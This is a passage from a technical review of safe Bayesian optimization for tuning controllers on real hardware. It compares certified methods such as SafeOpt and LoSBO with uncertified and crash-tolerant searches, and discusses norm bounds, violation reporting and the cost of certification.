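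The simulated robot arm in the GoSafeOpt study shows a similar gap with far more data. With a multiplier of 4, the nominal risk is about 0.003% per trial, so 4,000 trials should produce at most 0.13 failures on average, but there were about four. That rate of 0.1% is low enough for many machines, but it is at least 30 times the nominal risk. Multipliers are therefore useful for adjusting how cautious a search is, but not for measuring its risk.

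*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) goes further, arguing that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms that depend on an RKHS norm bound, because engineers cannot derive one. In its simulations, an invalid bound led to significant safety violations. The argument concerns what anyone can guarantee in advance, and neither it nor the hardware record shows that most searches fail.

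### Why the true number is probably higher

Papers count safety violations differently. Widmer and colleagues count trials with too large a joint error, Holzapfel and colleagues count crashes, and Yang and colleagues report only that they saw no "extreme unstable gaits". Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues report average collision costs, which can hide single bad episodes. The race car would have no violations if only crashes counted, and the altered drones might have more than four if broken limits counted.

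Large violations arguably deserve different treatment from small ones. *VABO* (2021) notes that many industrial systems tolerate small, short violations if they speed up the search, but not large ones, so its algorithm limits the total cost of violations instead of their number. For a pressure or vibration limit, the size and duration of the worst violation would be more useful to an engineer than a count, but few of the hardware studies report size or duration.

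Papers that acknowledge violations often don't report how many occurred. Duivenvoorden and colleagues, Zimmer and colleagues and the race-car group give no count in their text. Several groups also ran uncertified trials before the search to choose limits or kernel settings, and the totals would not include any violations in those trials.

The race-car group judged its wheel-slip limit too strict after the car had crossed it without trouble. That may be correct, but researchers who revise limits after seeing the data can always dismiss violations. Setting two limits in advance, an inner one for the algorithm and an outer one that marks real danger, would avoid this problem.

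*Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020) compared tuning methods before testing on a linear drive. In that comparison, SafeOpt with re-estimated kernel settings broke the limits more often than constrained Bayesian optimization, which has no certificate. The best gains were far from the limit, so the constrained search had little reason to go near it, while SafeOpt went there to enlarge its safe set. Keeping the kernel settings fixed reduced the violations but slowed the search. The group sensibly used the constrained method, with additional safety measures, on the real machine, so SafeOpt's poor result does not appear in any count of hardware violations. Menn and colleagues likewise link violations in two earlier studies to re-estimating kernel settings during a SafeOpt-MC search.

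Reporting standards do not yet require the missing information. Stenger and colleagues provide a ten-point checklist for publishing benchmark results, including the number of repetitions, all algorithm settings and a statistical test. They wrote it for searches without safety limits, so it has no entry for violations, though they briefly mention that counting violations can be informative when limits exist. They also call for a common understanding of "safety" that distinguishes deterministic guarantees, probabilistic guarantees and merely cautious exploration.

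A useful report on a certified search would give the number of complete runs, the number of trials near the border, each limit as set before the first trial, and the largest excess over each limit. It would also list the trials engineers ran to prepare the search. Most groups already have these numbers in their logs, so publishing them would take little work. Readers could then combine results from different machines.

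## How much of the safety came from starting points, priors and engineering?

Much of the safety of certified searches on real machines came from decisions that engineers made before the first trial. They picked a working starting point and a range of mostly harmless settings, and they often added a second safeguard. In four experiments that also ran an uncertified search, 63% to 95% of the uncertified trials stayed within the limit. The rest broke it, so the safety test still mattered there. On the full-size race car, by contrast, the engineers' prior already classified the final setting as safe before the first lap.

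### What people supplied

Every certified search needs a safe starting point, a range of allowed settings and an assumption about how sharply the machine responds to changes in those settings. The table shows where the starting point and that assumption came from in eight hardware studies, and what protection remained if the certificate was wrong.

| Study | Safe seed | Source of kernel settings or slope limit | Multiplier | Other protection |
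|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues, first drone flights | Stable but poor gains | Chosen before the flights | 2 | Separate controllers for the other directions |
| Holzapfel and colleagues, drone | Firmware gains | Simulation, plus measured noise | 2 | Return to firmware gains after an alarm |
| Kirschner and colleagues, proton accelerator at low current | Working but deliberately poor setting | Experts chose input ranges to suit it | 1 | Margin, short steps, interlock, operators with live plots |
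| König and colleagues, rotary drive | Cautious gains from a physical model | Assumed in advance | 3 | Changing conditions entered the model |
| Schillinger and colleagues, fuel system | Central safe point | Learned during the search, with caps | Not given | Every move passed through the centre |
| Sukhija and colleagues, robot arm | 0.6 times the manufacturer's stiffness | Assumed in advance | 3 | Backup controller, wall drawn larger than it was |
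| Widmer and colleagues, quadruped | Roughly hand-tuned gains | Assumed, longer than in simulation | Probably 4 | Backup controller in uncertified trials |
| Menn and colleagues, test car | Conservative setting | Experts and simulation | Not used for safety | Copilot with live plots |

Before the certified search began, engineers had already run or calculated each of these seeds, so they had solved the hard problem of finding a setting that works at all.

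The input range excludes settings that an expert already distrusts. On the robot arm, the engineers' range, not the certificate, kept the search from trying stiffer gains in two directions. Most groups also state the length scale as a share of the range, so doubling the range while keeping the same share doubles every certified step.

Several groups also used uncertified trials on the real machine, such as the SwissFEL team's scans of single settings. Those trials relied on human judgement alone for safety.

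The noise level is the only input an engineer can measure without much risk, by repeating the seed several times. Stenger and colleagues recommend this for ordinary searches too. But the noise may differ at other settings.

### Rules of thumb in place of the proof

Fixing the multiplier at 2 or 3, as most applications do, often voids the proof, though Stenger and colleagues say it may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. (They list the rotary-drive study under 2, although it used 3.)

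Many studies also fix the kernel settings by hand. The proof assumes fixed settings and holds if they are right, but engineers rarely have firm grounds for choosing the values. Stenger and colleagues say it is not always clear how to determine them for a truly unknown function. Advice for ordinary Bayesian optimization can even be wrong for certified search. Longer length scales have improved ordinary searches over many parameters, but in a certified search they let each step go further from the points already tested.

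Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect of such rules in simulation. They generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with a true RKHS norm of 10, and ran every algorithm 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. SafeOpt received the correct kernel and a slope limit 10% above the function's steepest slope, and each run started in the same safe region as the best setting. An engineer with a new machine could not count on any of these conditions.

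| What the algorithm relied on | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final score (best possible = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (exact) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
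| LoSBO, correct slope limit and noise limit | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

The 28.6% failure rate used earlier to judge clean hardware records is therefore the rate on the worst of the 100 functions, and the average over all of them is 3.95%. Nine clean runs are enough to rule out a rate of 28.6%, but ruling out 3.95% takes 75, and no hardware study comes near that number.

With the norm bound set to a quarter of its true value, the average failure rate across functions stayed under the 1% the user requested. But the guarantee is meant to hold for every function, and on one function it failed in 13.4% of runs. An engineer with one machine can't know in advance whether it resembles the average function or the worst one.

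Runs with the exact norm bound had no violations, but almost a third of them never started exploring, probably because the seed's safety margin was too small. With the noise settings in these tests, one reading at the seed leaves an uncertainty of about 0.1, and the formula gives a multiplier of about 10.4, so the reading must exceed the threshold by roughly 1.0 for the seed to pass the safety test. The required margin rises to 2.0 with a norm bound of 20 and falls to 0.2 with a fixed multiplier of 2. A valid certificate therefore needs at least five times the seed margin that a practical search does.

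Fiedler and colleagues also tested a kernel of the right type with a length scale four times too long. They report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs but in only 9.43% of the 10,000 runs on the worst function. An average can't exceed the worst case, so one of the figures must be wrong, though both are far above 1%. A length scale five times too short slowed the search. Using a different type of kernel with the right length scale made almost no difference, which suggests engineers should focus on the length scale.

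### Why no one can calculate the norm bound

The exact bound would at least give a valid certificate, if someone could calculate it. Fiedler and colleagues review the known ways of expressing the RKHS norm and find none that turns engineering knowledge into a numerical value.

Some methods estimate the norm from the function's values at many points. These estimates are generally lower bounds, but the certificate needs an upper bound. The methods also need exact values across the whole range of inputs, including the unsafe ones.

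For many kernels, the norm also measures the function's frequency content, giving more weight to rapid variation. This helps intuition but doesn't give a value for the norm. A drive engineer may know the frequencies at which an axis vibrates, but those describe motion over time at one setting. The norm depends on how the safety value varies between settings, and engineers have no reference data on that.

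The problem attracted little attention partly because most uses of kernels don't need the number. The theory of support vector machines, a common classification method, generally requires only that the target function belong to a suitable family.

Choosing a very large bound does not solve the problem. No one can say how large it must be, since a drop as sharp as a robot's fall can raise the norm from 3 to 170, and the last SafeOpt rows in the table show how an excessive bound affects the search. An engineer also cannot tune the multiplier by trial and error, because the errors would be the violations that the certificate is supposed to prevent.

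### A slope limit instead

LoSBO replaces the norm bound with a limit on the slope and a limit on the noise. A slope limit is a weaker assumption, which a standard inequality makes precise. For two settings a distance r apart,

|f(a) − f(a′)| ≤ B · √(2·(k(0) − k(r))),

where B is the norm bound and k the kernel. Tokmak and colleagues use this inequality in their algorithm for unusual noise. For the Matérn-3/2 kernel with a prior standard deviation of 1, the right-hand side is at most √3·B·r. A norm bound of 1.5 thus implies that the safety value changes by no more than 2.6 per length scale.

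A limit on a curve's slope does not imply a limit on its norm, because a curve with a kink can have a gentle slope everywhere and still have an infinite norm under this kernel. The combined limit on the proton accelerator had kinks where one signal overtook another, so a slope limit could have covered it but no norm bound could.

LoSBO has its own drawbacks. It uses a single bound on steepness for the whole range, so a machine with one sharp edge, such as the simulated inverter, would force tiny steps everywhere. Fiedler and colleagues also have no proof that LoSBO finds the best reachable setting, and they suspect that it could fail to explore in unusual situations, though they saw no such failure. But the engineer can re-estimate the kernel settings during the search, because they no longer affect safety.

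If noise can shift readings by up to 0.1 and the noise limit is set to match, LoSBO keeps the true value above the threshold, but a reading may still fall up to 0.1 below it and trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling the noise limit where false alarms are a serious problem, and they did so in their own tests. Those tests took the slope limit from the test function itself, so they don't cover what happens when an engineer guesses it too low.

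The steering experiment by Menn and colleagues was the first use of a LoSBO-type method on hardware. Each trial was one lap, and the car didn't stop between laps. The algorithm chose the next setting during the current lap but enlarged the safe set using only data from finished laps.

In the first search, the group assumed that over the tuned parameter's whole range, the largest path error could change by at most 4 m and the turning rate by at most 1.5 rad/s. The turning-rate assumption kept the steps short. The turning rate had to stay below 0.2 rad/s, so even from a setting where the car did not turn at all, a step could cover at most 13% of the range. Subtracting a noise limit of 0.1 rad/s, the value in the group's simulations, halves that to 7%. The search still covered nearly the whole safe region in 15 laps.

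For the search over three parameters, the group raised the path-error figure to 10 m but kept the turning-rate figure at 1.5, although its simulations had used 3. The lower value doubles the certified step for that limit, and the paper's only stated reasons for it are expert knowledge and insights from simulation. No violations occurred, which is consistent with 1.5 being right, but 13 laps are a weak check.

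Menn and colleagues conclude that the car improved "without strong reliance on expert knowledge". This understates the role of the experts, who supplied the slope limits, the input range, the starting point and both safety thresholds. The method changed the kind of knowledge required. Automotive engineers can debate, for example, how fast a turning rate might change with a steering gain.

### Estimating the bound from data

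Other researchers keep the norm and try to estimate it during the search. *PACSBO* (2024) does this and includes a test on a real Furuta pendulum, the balancing rig that GoSafe also used. It tuned two gains in 15 trials without a failure and without a norm bound supplied in advance. That result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 18% per trial.

A follow-up, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), tests the norm estimate on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10. The estimate was too low in two cases, and it approached the true value as data accumulated. Two failures in 200 are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The paper also runs SafeOpt with guessed norm bounds. A guess of 1 led to frequent violations, including crashes of a simulated moon lander, while a guess of 25 mostly led to overly cautious exploration or early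 stopping. The paper's own method then tuned the balancing controller of a real pendulum.

Safe data contain little evidence about unsafe places. In the worked example, the measurements at the seed and at a setting 0.47 length scales away are both 1.5. The least complex function through those two points has a norm of 1.6. If the true function falls from 1.5 to −1.5 a little further on, within a tenth of a length scale, its norm is at least 18. Both functions fit the data equally well. Any estimate of the norm above 1.6 therefore depends on an assumption about the untested region, and the 200 test functions came from the family that the method assumes.

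Even a perfect estimate would not make the search fast, because the exact bound stopped almost a third of SafeOpt's runs in tests by Fiedler and colleagues. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) addresses the estimate itself. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) instead computes its own uncertainty bands between trials. In 20 trials on a Furuta pendulum, starting from a single safe setting, it found a controller that made the pendulum sway much less around the upright position.

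### Knowledge from similar machines

A manufacturer that has tuned many copies of a machine knows more than any single search could reveal. It could pass on this knowledge as a prior, through either the kernel hyperparameters or the starting prediction for untried machine settings.

The starting prediction is the riskier choice. In the worked example, the model predicts 0 everywhere before the first trial, so it certifies nothing without data. Suppose the engineer instead copies a prediction of 1.0 from a sister machine and sets the uncertainty to 0.3. With a multiplier of 2, the pessimistic value is 0.4 at every setting, so the model certifies the entire range before the new machine has moved. Safety then depends on how alike the two machines are. The race-car team relied on a similar prior, a formula from experience, and the real car did not match it.

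Stenger and colleagues report that Culha and others (2020) improved the search on one small robot by using what they had learned on a slightly different one as the starting prediction. That search had no safety limits, so a wrong prediction would only waste a few trials. Stenger and colleagues count only three of 110 hardware studies that used a starting prediction other than a constant, but they seem to have missed at least two, the race car and the hockey robot with its library of simulated behaviours.

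Passing on only the kernel settings is more cautious, because untried settings still count as unsafe until nearby data show they are safe. The kernel settings can also be tested directly. A firm with 20 positioning stages could fit the kernel settings to 19 of them and check whether the resulting bounds contain the measurements from the last, leaving out each stage in turn. Twenty successes would rule out a failure rate above 14% for the next stage of the same type. A rule-of-thumb length scale usually lacks even this modest evidence from real machines.

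### Separating the certificate from the rest

If a search without a certificate breaks the limit within the same input range, the range alone did not provide the safety. Four of the earlier experiments allow a rough measurement of how much of the safety came from the range.

| Machine | Trials within the limit without a certificate |
|---|---|
| Quadruped, simulated | 95% (trot), 92% (crawl) |
| Miniature race car | 90% |
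| Rotary drive, simulated | 72% |
| Balancing pendulum | 63% |

These shares depend on the optimizer as well as on the input range, since some methods jump further than others. They also overstate how safe a whole search is. Even if a good input range gives each trial a 95% chance of being safe, 50 independent trials have only about an 8% chance of all being safe.

The pendulum and miniature car experiments show that the range alone was not enough for safety, but they are weaker evidence about the certificate. On the pendulum, the uncertified search also assumed a length scale ten times as long as GoSafe's, so the certificate was not the only difference. On the car, SafeOpt still broke the limit in 7.6% of laps, so its certificate removed only about a quarter of the violations. The second drone experiment by Berkenkamp and colleagues is the cleanest comparison, because removing only the safety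 limit led to an unsafe trial that did not depend on gains already known to crash the drone. Uncertified runs also tripped the proton accelerator, which suggests that the certificate mattered there too, although one uncertified method finished its low-current run without a trip.

When the best setting lies close to the seed, a simple rule of taking small steps might have been enough for safety. The rotary drive is the clearest case, because its best controller gains were only about three quarters of a length scale from the start. The uncertified search in the table probably broke limits there because it could jump across the range, and a cap on step size would have prevented most of those violations without a proof. The later robot-arm test with CoLSafe is similar, since it began at the manufacturer's settings and the range ended a fifth above them.

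The race car experiment is stronger evidence that the certificate added little. The engineers' formula had already allowed every grip factor up to about 0.90, so a written instruction to stay below 0.90 would also have permitted the final setting of 0.83.

Settings near the optimum can still be unsafe, however. At full beam current, the searches on the proton accelerator started from operators' settings that were already close to the best, yet two of the searches tripped the machine.

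For the robot arm in the GoSafeOpt study, the positioning stage and the test car, nobody ran an uncertified search on the same hardware, so the results support neither inference. The test car offers some indirect evidence. Its best setting in the first search lay near the edge of the safe region, and in the group's simulations one controller followed the bends closely but oscillated on the straight. A search based only on tracking error could have favoured that controller. But SafeOpt-MC also avoided such controllers in simulation, so this evidence supports having some safety test, not the slope limit in particular.

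An experimenter could settle the question on a machine that tolerates violations by running the same search many times and switching off only the safety test in half of the runs. Every run would start from the same seed and use the same range and kernel settings. The second drone experiment has this design but reports a single comparison.

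## What did the guarantees add over methods that have none?

In the few hardware tests that ran certified and uncertified searches side by side, the certificate reduced limit violations without making the final result worse. In other tests it required many extra trials, often to avoid failures that would have had only minor consequences. Most researchers who tune controllers on real machines use no certificate.

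### Why most groups do without one

Of the 110 hardware papers that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, 57 use plain Bayesian optimization and 16 use safe exploration. Ten use methods that learn limits but may break them during the search, and five use methods that allow for trials that fail outright. A few papers fall into more than one group.

Failure often does little harm. Laboratory rigs such as pendulums and small drones account for 26 of the 110 papers, and a pendulum that falls over can start again. In other studies, something outside the algorithm limits the damage, such as the supports that Zhai and colleagues put under their trotting robot. But the 57 papers also include work on exosuits and prostheses that people were wearing, where a bad trial could hurt someone. A plain optimizer doesn't check whether settings are safe before trying them, so in those studies the protection had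 to come from the range of settings, the device or a supervisor.

Some of these groups dealt with failures by hand. Marco and others (2016) gave crashed trials a fixed penalty when tuning a robot arm to balance a pole. Calandra and others (2016) used the data their two-legged walker recorded before it crashed.

### A quadruped without a certificate

Two studies ran searches without safety guarantees on the Unitree Go1, the robot on which Widmer and colleagues had tested a certified search. In one of them, *Online Optimization of Central Pattern Generators for Quadruped Locomotion*, Zhang, Bellegarda and colleagues (2024) tuned the robot's walk. Their controller has one oscillator per leg, modelled on the nerve circuits that produce walking rhythms in animals, and eight adjustable parameters such as foot clearance and swing frequency.

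The robot walked on a treadmill while the software changed the settings. Each trial lasted 4.5 seconds, of which the first 1.5 blended the old settings into the new ones. The last 3 seconds counted towards the score, which rewarded the right speed and low energy use. After two random settings, the algorithm always chose the setting with the highest value of

μ + βσ.

This rule adds the uncertainty that SafeOpt's safety test subtracts, so an unknown setting becomes more attractive. The multiplier β began at 5 and shrank by 30% per trial after the tenth trial. By trial 20 it had fallen to 0.14, and the search had almost stopped exploring.

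The robot learned to hold 0.4 m/s in fewer than 40 trials, or under three minutes. It needed about 20 more trials to adapt to a 10-degree slope, and it adapted to a load of 15 kg, which is 125% of its own mass. When the slope or load changed, the multiplier restarted at only 1.5, because Zhang and colleagues expected too much exploration in harder conditions could make the robot fall. They don't say how often it fell on hardware, and they name the lack of safety guarantees as a limitation.

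The ranges allowed for the settings probably provided most of the protection. Foot clearance, for example, could vary only between 6 and 10 cm. Starting with random settings makes sense only if nearly all combinations in the ranges keep the robot from falling. A separate posture controller also kept the trunk level.

Bellegarda, Shafiee and colleagues (2024), in *Quadruped-Frog*, taught the same type of robot to jump. They tuned how hard the feet pushed in each direction and for how long. After tests in simulation, the robot made 20 jumps for each type of jump they optimized on hardware. It reached 0.5 m forwards, with the best jump at trial 17.

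A fall scored zero, so that the robot could not earn a high score by throwing itself forwards. Bellegarda and colleagues, too, do not report how many times the robot fell during tuning. The one fall they describe happened in a later test on rough ground, after they had switched off the posture control.

Their optimizer was a tree-structured Parzen estimator rather than a Gaussian process. It models the better and the worse trials separately and favours settings typical of the better ones. It assumes that settings near good ones tend to be good, but it does not model the score as a smooth function. The sudden drop in score from a good jump to a fall, which makes falls hard to certify, should therefore affect it less.

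### Learning from crashes

Plain optimization needs some way to score a crash, but a crashed trial may give no usable measurement. Learning with crash constraints handles this by recording whether each trial succeeded, and a performance score only if it did. The algorithm then avoids the regions where trials failed.

The simplest way to handle a crash is to give it a fixed penalty, but this creates an artificial sudden drop in the score, which a Gaussian process models badly. One alternative is to record the model's pessimistic prediction for the crashed setting as if it were a measurement. Another is to train a second model that predicts the chance of success. In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (2020), Marco, Baumann and colleagues built a single Gaussian process that learns from both scores and crashes, and used it to tune a quadruped on hardware.

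They combined this model with constrained Bayesian optimization, which often ranks settings by

chance of success × expected improvement.

Suppose setting A has an expected improvement of 1.0 and a 60% chance of success, while setting B has 0.5 and 99%. A crash-tolerant search that multiplies the two numbers scores A at 0.60 and B at about 0.50, so it tries A. A certified search with a multiplier of 2 would allow only B. If A fails, the crash-tolerant search loses one trial but learns where part of the unsafe region is. Its yes-or-no record gives no warning before that first failure, whereas a measured safety value shows the margin shrinking.

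*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) also removes the performance score. In its method, CrashPBO, a person watches the robot and either says which of two trials was better or reports a crash. For every crash, the software adds artificial comparisons in which the crashed setting loses to every setting that succeeded, so 12 successes and 3 crashes add 36 comparisons. A "crash" can be any behaviour the person rejects, as long as the robot can recover from it.

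The group tested CrashPBO on three robots: a Crazyflie drone doing backflips, a Furuta pendulum swinging itself upright, and the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that a person steered.

| Hardware task | Tuned quantities | Trials | Reported as crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone backflip | 2 | 15 for each of three users | 2–3 per user |
| Pendulum | 3 | 20 | 8 |
| Pendulum with a 5 g weight | 3 | 20 | 6 |
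| Unicycle robot, figure eight | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Unicycle robot, ramp | 4 | 20 | 3 |

The users rejected between a fifth and a quarter of all trials, far more than any certified hardware search with a published count. Not all of these were accidents, since on the ramp they rejected settings that made the robot turn too slowly, and on the pendulum four of the first eight "crashes" were successful but too violent.

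Each drone user ended up with a different backflip (small, round or fast), which no single score would have produced. On the pendulum, CrashPBO failed to swing up in 10 of 40 trials across both set-ups, compared with 16 for the same method without crash reports and 21 for random settings. The difference from random settings is probably real, but the difference from the version without crash reports could be chance. Giving feedback also takes the person's time, as 20 trials took about 15 minutes with feedback and 5 without.

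No certified method ran on these robots. The group compared CrashPBO with SafeOpt only on artificial functions, where about half of the range counted as a crash. With the correct kernel settings, SafeOpt rarely crashed but found no better solutions than random search did. With rule-of-thumb settings, it crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO, which does not certify safety. SafeOpt sometimes never left its first safe region, probably because a limit that excludes half the range can split the rest into disconnected regions.

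### What certification costs

Certified search usually needs more trials than methods without guarantees. Whether that matters depends on how many extra trials it takes to avoid one violation, which can be roughly calculated from three of the earlier comparisons.

| Comparison | Extra trials for the certified search | Violations avoided | Extra trials per violation avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary drive, simulated (GoOSE) | 17.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
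| Balancing pendulum, hardware (GoSafe) | At least 92–102 | 7–10 | At least 9–15 |
| Miniature race car, hardware (SafeOpt) | 0 | 1.7 per run | 0 |

In the drone backflip experiments, flights that crashed took a median of 75 seconds and flights that did not took 25, so each crash took up the time of two extra flights. If a certificate needed 3.5 extra trials for each violation it prevented, as in the simulated drive, it would have taken more time than it saved on this task. This calculation leaves out wear and broken parts, which can easily reverse the result.

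Of the three experiments, only the one on the race car gave the safe and unsafe methods equal budgets. SafeOpt was run for as many laps as GP-UCB, which ignored the safety limit, and found a faster best lap. On the SwissFEL X-ray laser, the safe search also improved faster than the unsafe one. On the proton accelerator at low current, the safe and unsafe searches reached about the same result.

In the race-car and SwissFEL tests, the safety limit applied to the quantity being optimized, which was lap time for the car and pulse energy for SwissFEL. Unsafe settings were therefore also poor ones, and avoiding them saved trials. A limit on vibration is different because the best controller gains may be far from it. *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* describes such a case on the axis of a grinding machine. After 50 simulated trials each, SafeOpt had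 found worse gains than constrained optimization and had used more computing time.

On the real grinding machine, the group used constrained optimization and added a routine that detects the critical gains, beyond which the axis becomes unstable. The software then penalised settings close to those gains. The routine deliberately seeks out the stability limit, whereas a certified search infers it from settings further away. The group could do this safely for the workpiece because it tuned the axis in a special mode without grinding.

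Several certified hardware searches, including the one on the Go1 quadruped, have no uncertified run on the same machine for comparison. The uncertified Go1 studies can't serve as that comparison because they tuned different quantities and did not count falls.

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) tests a method that lets the user choose what share of trials may break the limit and adjusts its caution to match. The more violations the user tolerated, the closer the search came to the best setting. SafeOpt, which aims for no violations, still had some in the same tests.

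Confinement near the seed is a further cost. GoSafeOpt can cross unsafe gaps, but it needs a backup controller and a fully measured state.

Computing time matters more when trials are short. Late in the arm simulation, SafeOpt needed an hour to make each choice. That would be far too long for a robot that changes its gait every 4.5 seconds, but it would hardly matter for a building with one trial a day.

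Searching over only a few quantities is less of a limitation than it seems. According to Stenger and colleagues, the vast majority of hardware studies tune fewer than ten quantities, whatever method they use, because a standard controller has only a few gains. The safe search on SwissFEL tuned 24, more than most studies without guarantees.

The kernel settings probably take more of an engineer's time. A plain search can estimate them from its own data, starting with a few trials spread over the whole range. For ordinary tuning, Stenger and colleagues suggest four more initial trials than there are quantities to tune, or seven for three gains. If half the range were unsafe, three or four of those seven would fail. A certified search can't run trials across the whole range like this, so someone has to choose the settings in advance.

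### When a certificate is worth its price

A certificate is worthwhile if a failure would be worse than running the trials needed to avoid it. This is plausible for a proton beam that takes a long time to restart, a fuel pipe under high pressure, a patient, or a production machine that would spoil a workpiece. CrashPBO excludes such cases when recovery from a failure is impossible. A drone that someone can pick up and fly again does not need a certificate, unless its parts are expensive or nobody is there to reset it.

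The engineer also needs a setting that is known to be safe, with a clear margin to the limit. Machines already in use normally have one. For a new machine, finding the first working setting may be the most dangerous part, and the certificate does not cover it. CrashPBO requires only one of its first two settings to succeed, and the other may crash.

Finally, some measured signal has to worsen gradually before the failure, and the engineer has to know roughly how fast. Beam losses, rail pressure and vibration usually meet this condition, although merging many loss signals into one may have broken it on the proton accelerator. A fall often comes without warning, and no sensor measures a user's dislike of a backflip. If there is no such signal but failure is expensive, neither a certificate nor crash feedback is enough. The engineer then has to narrow the range, do most of the search in simulation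 as Yang and colleagues did for the walking robot Cassie, or build a support that catches the machine when it fails.
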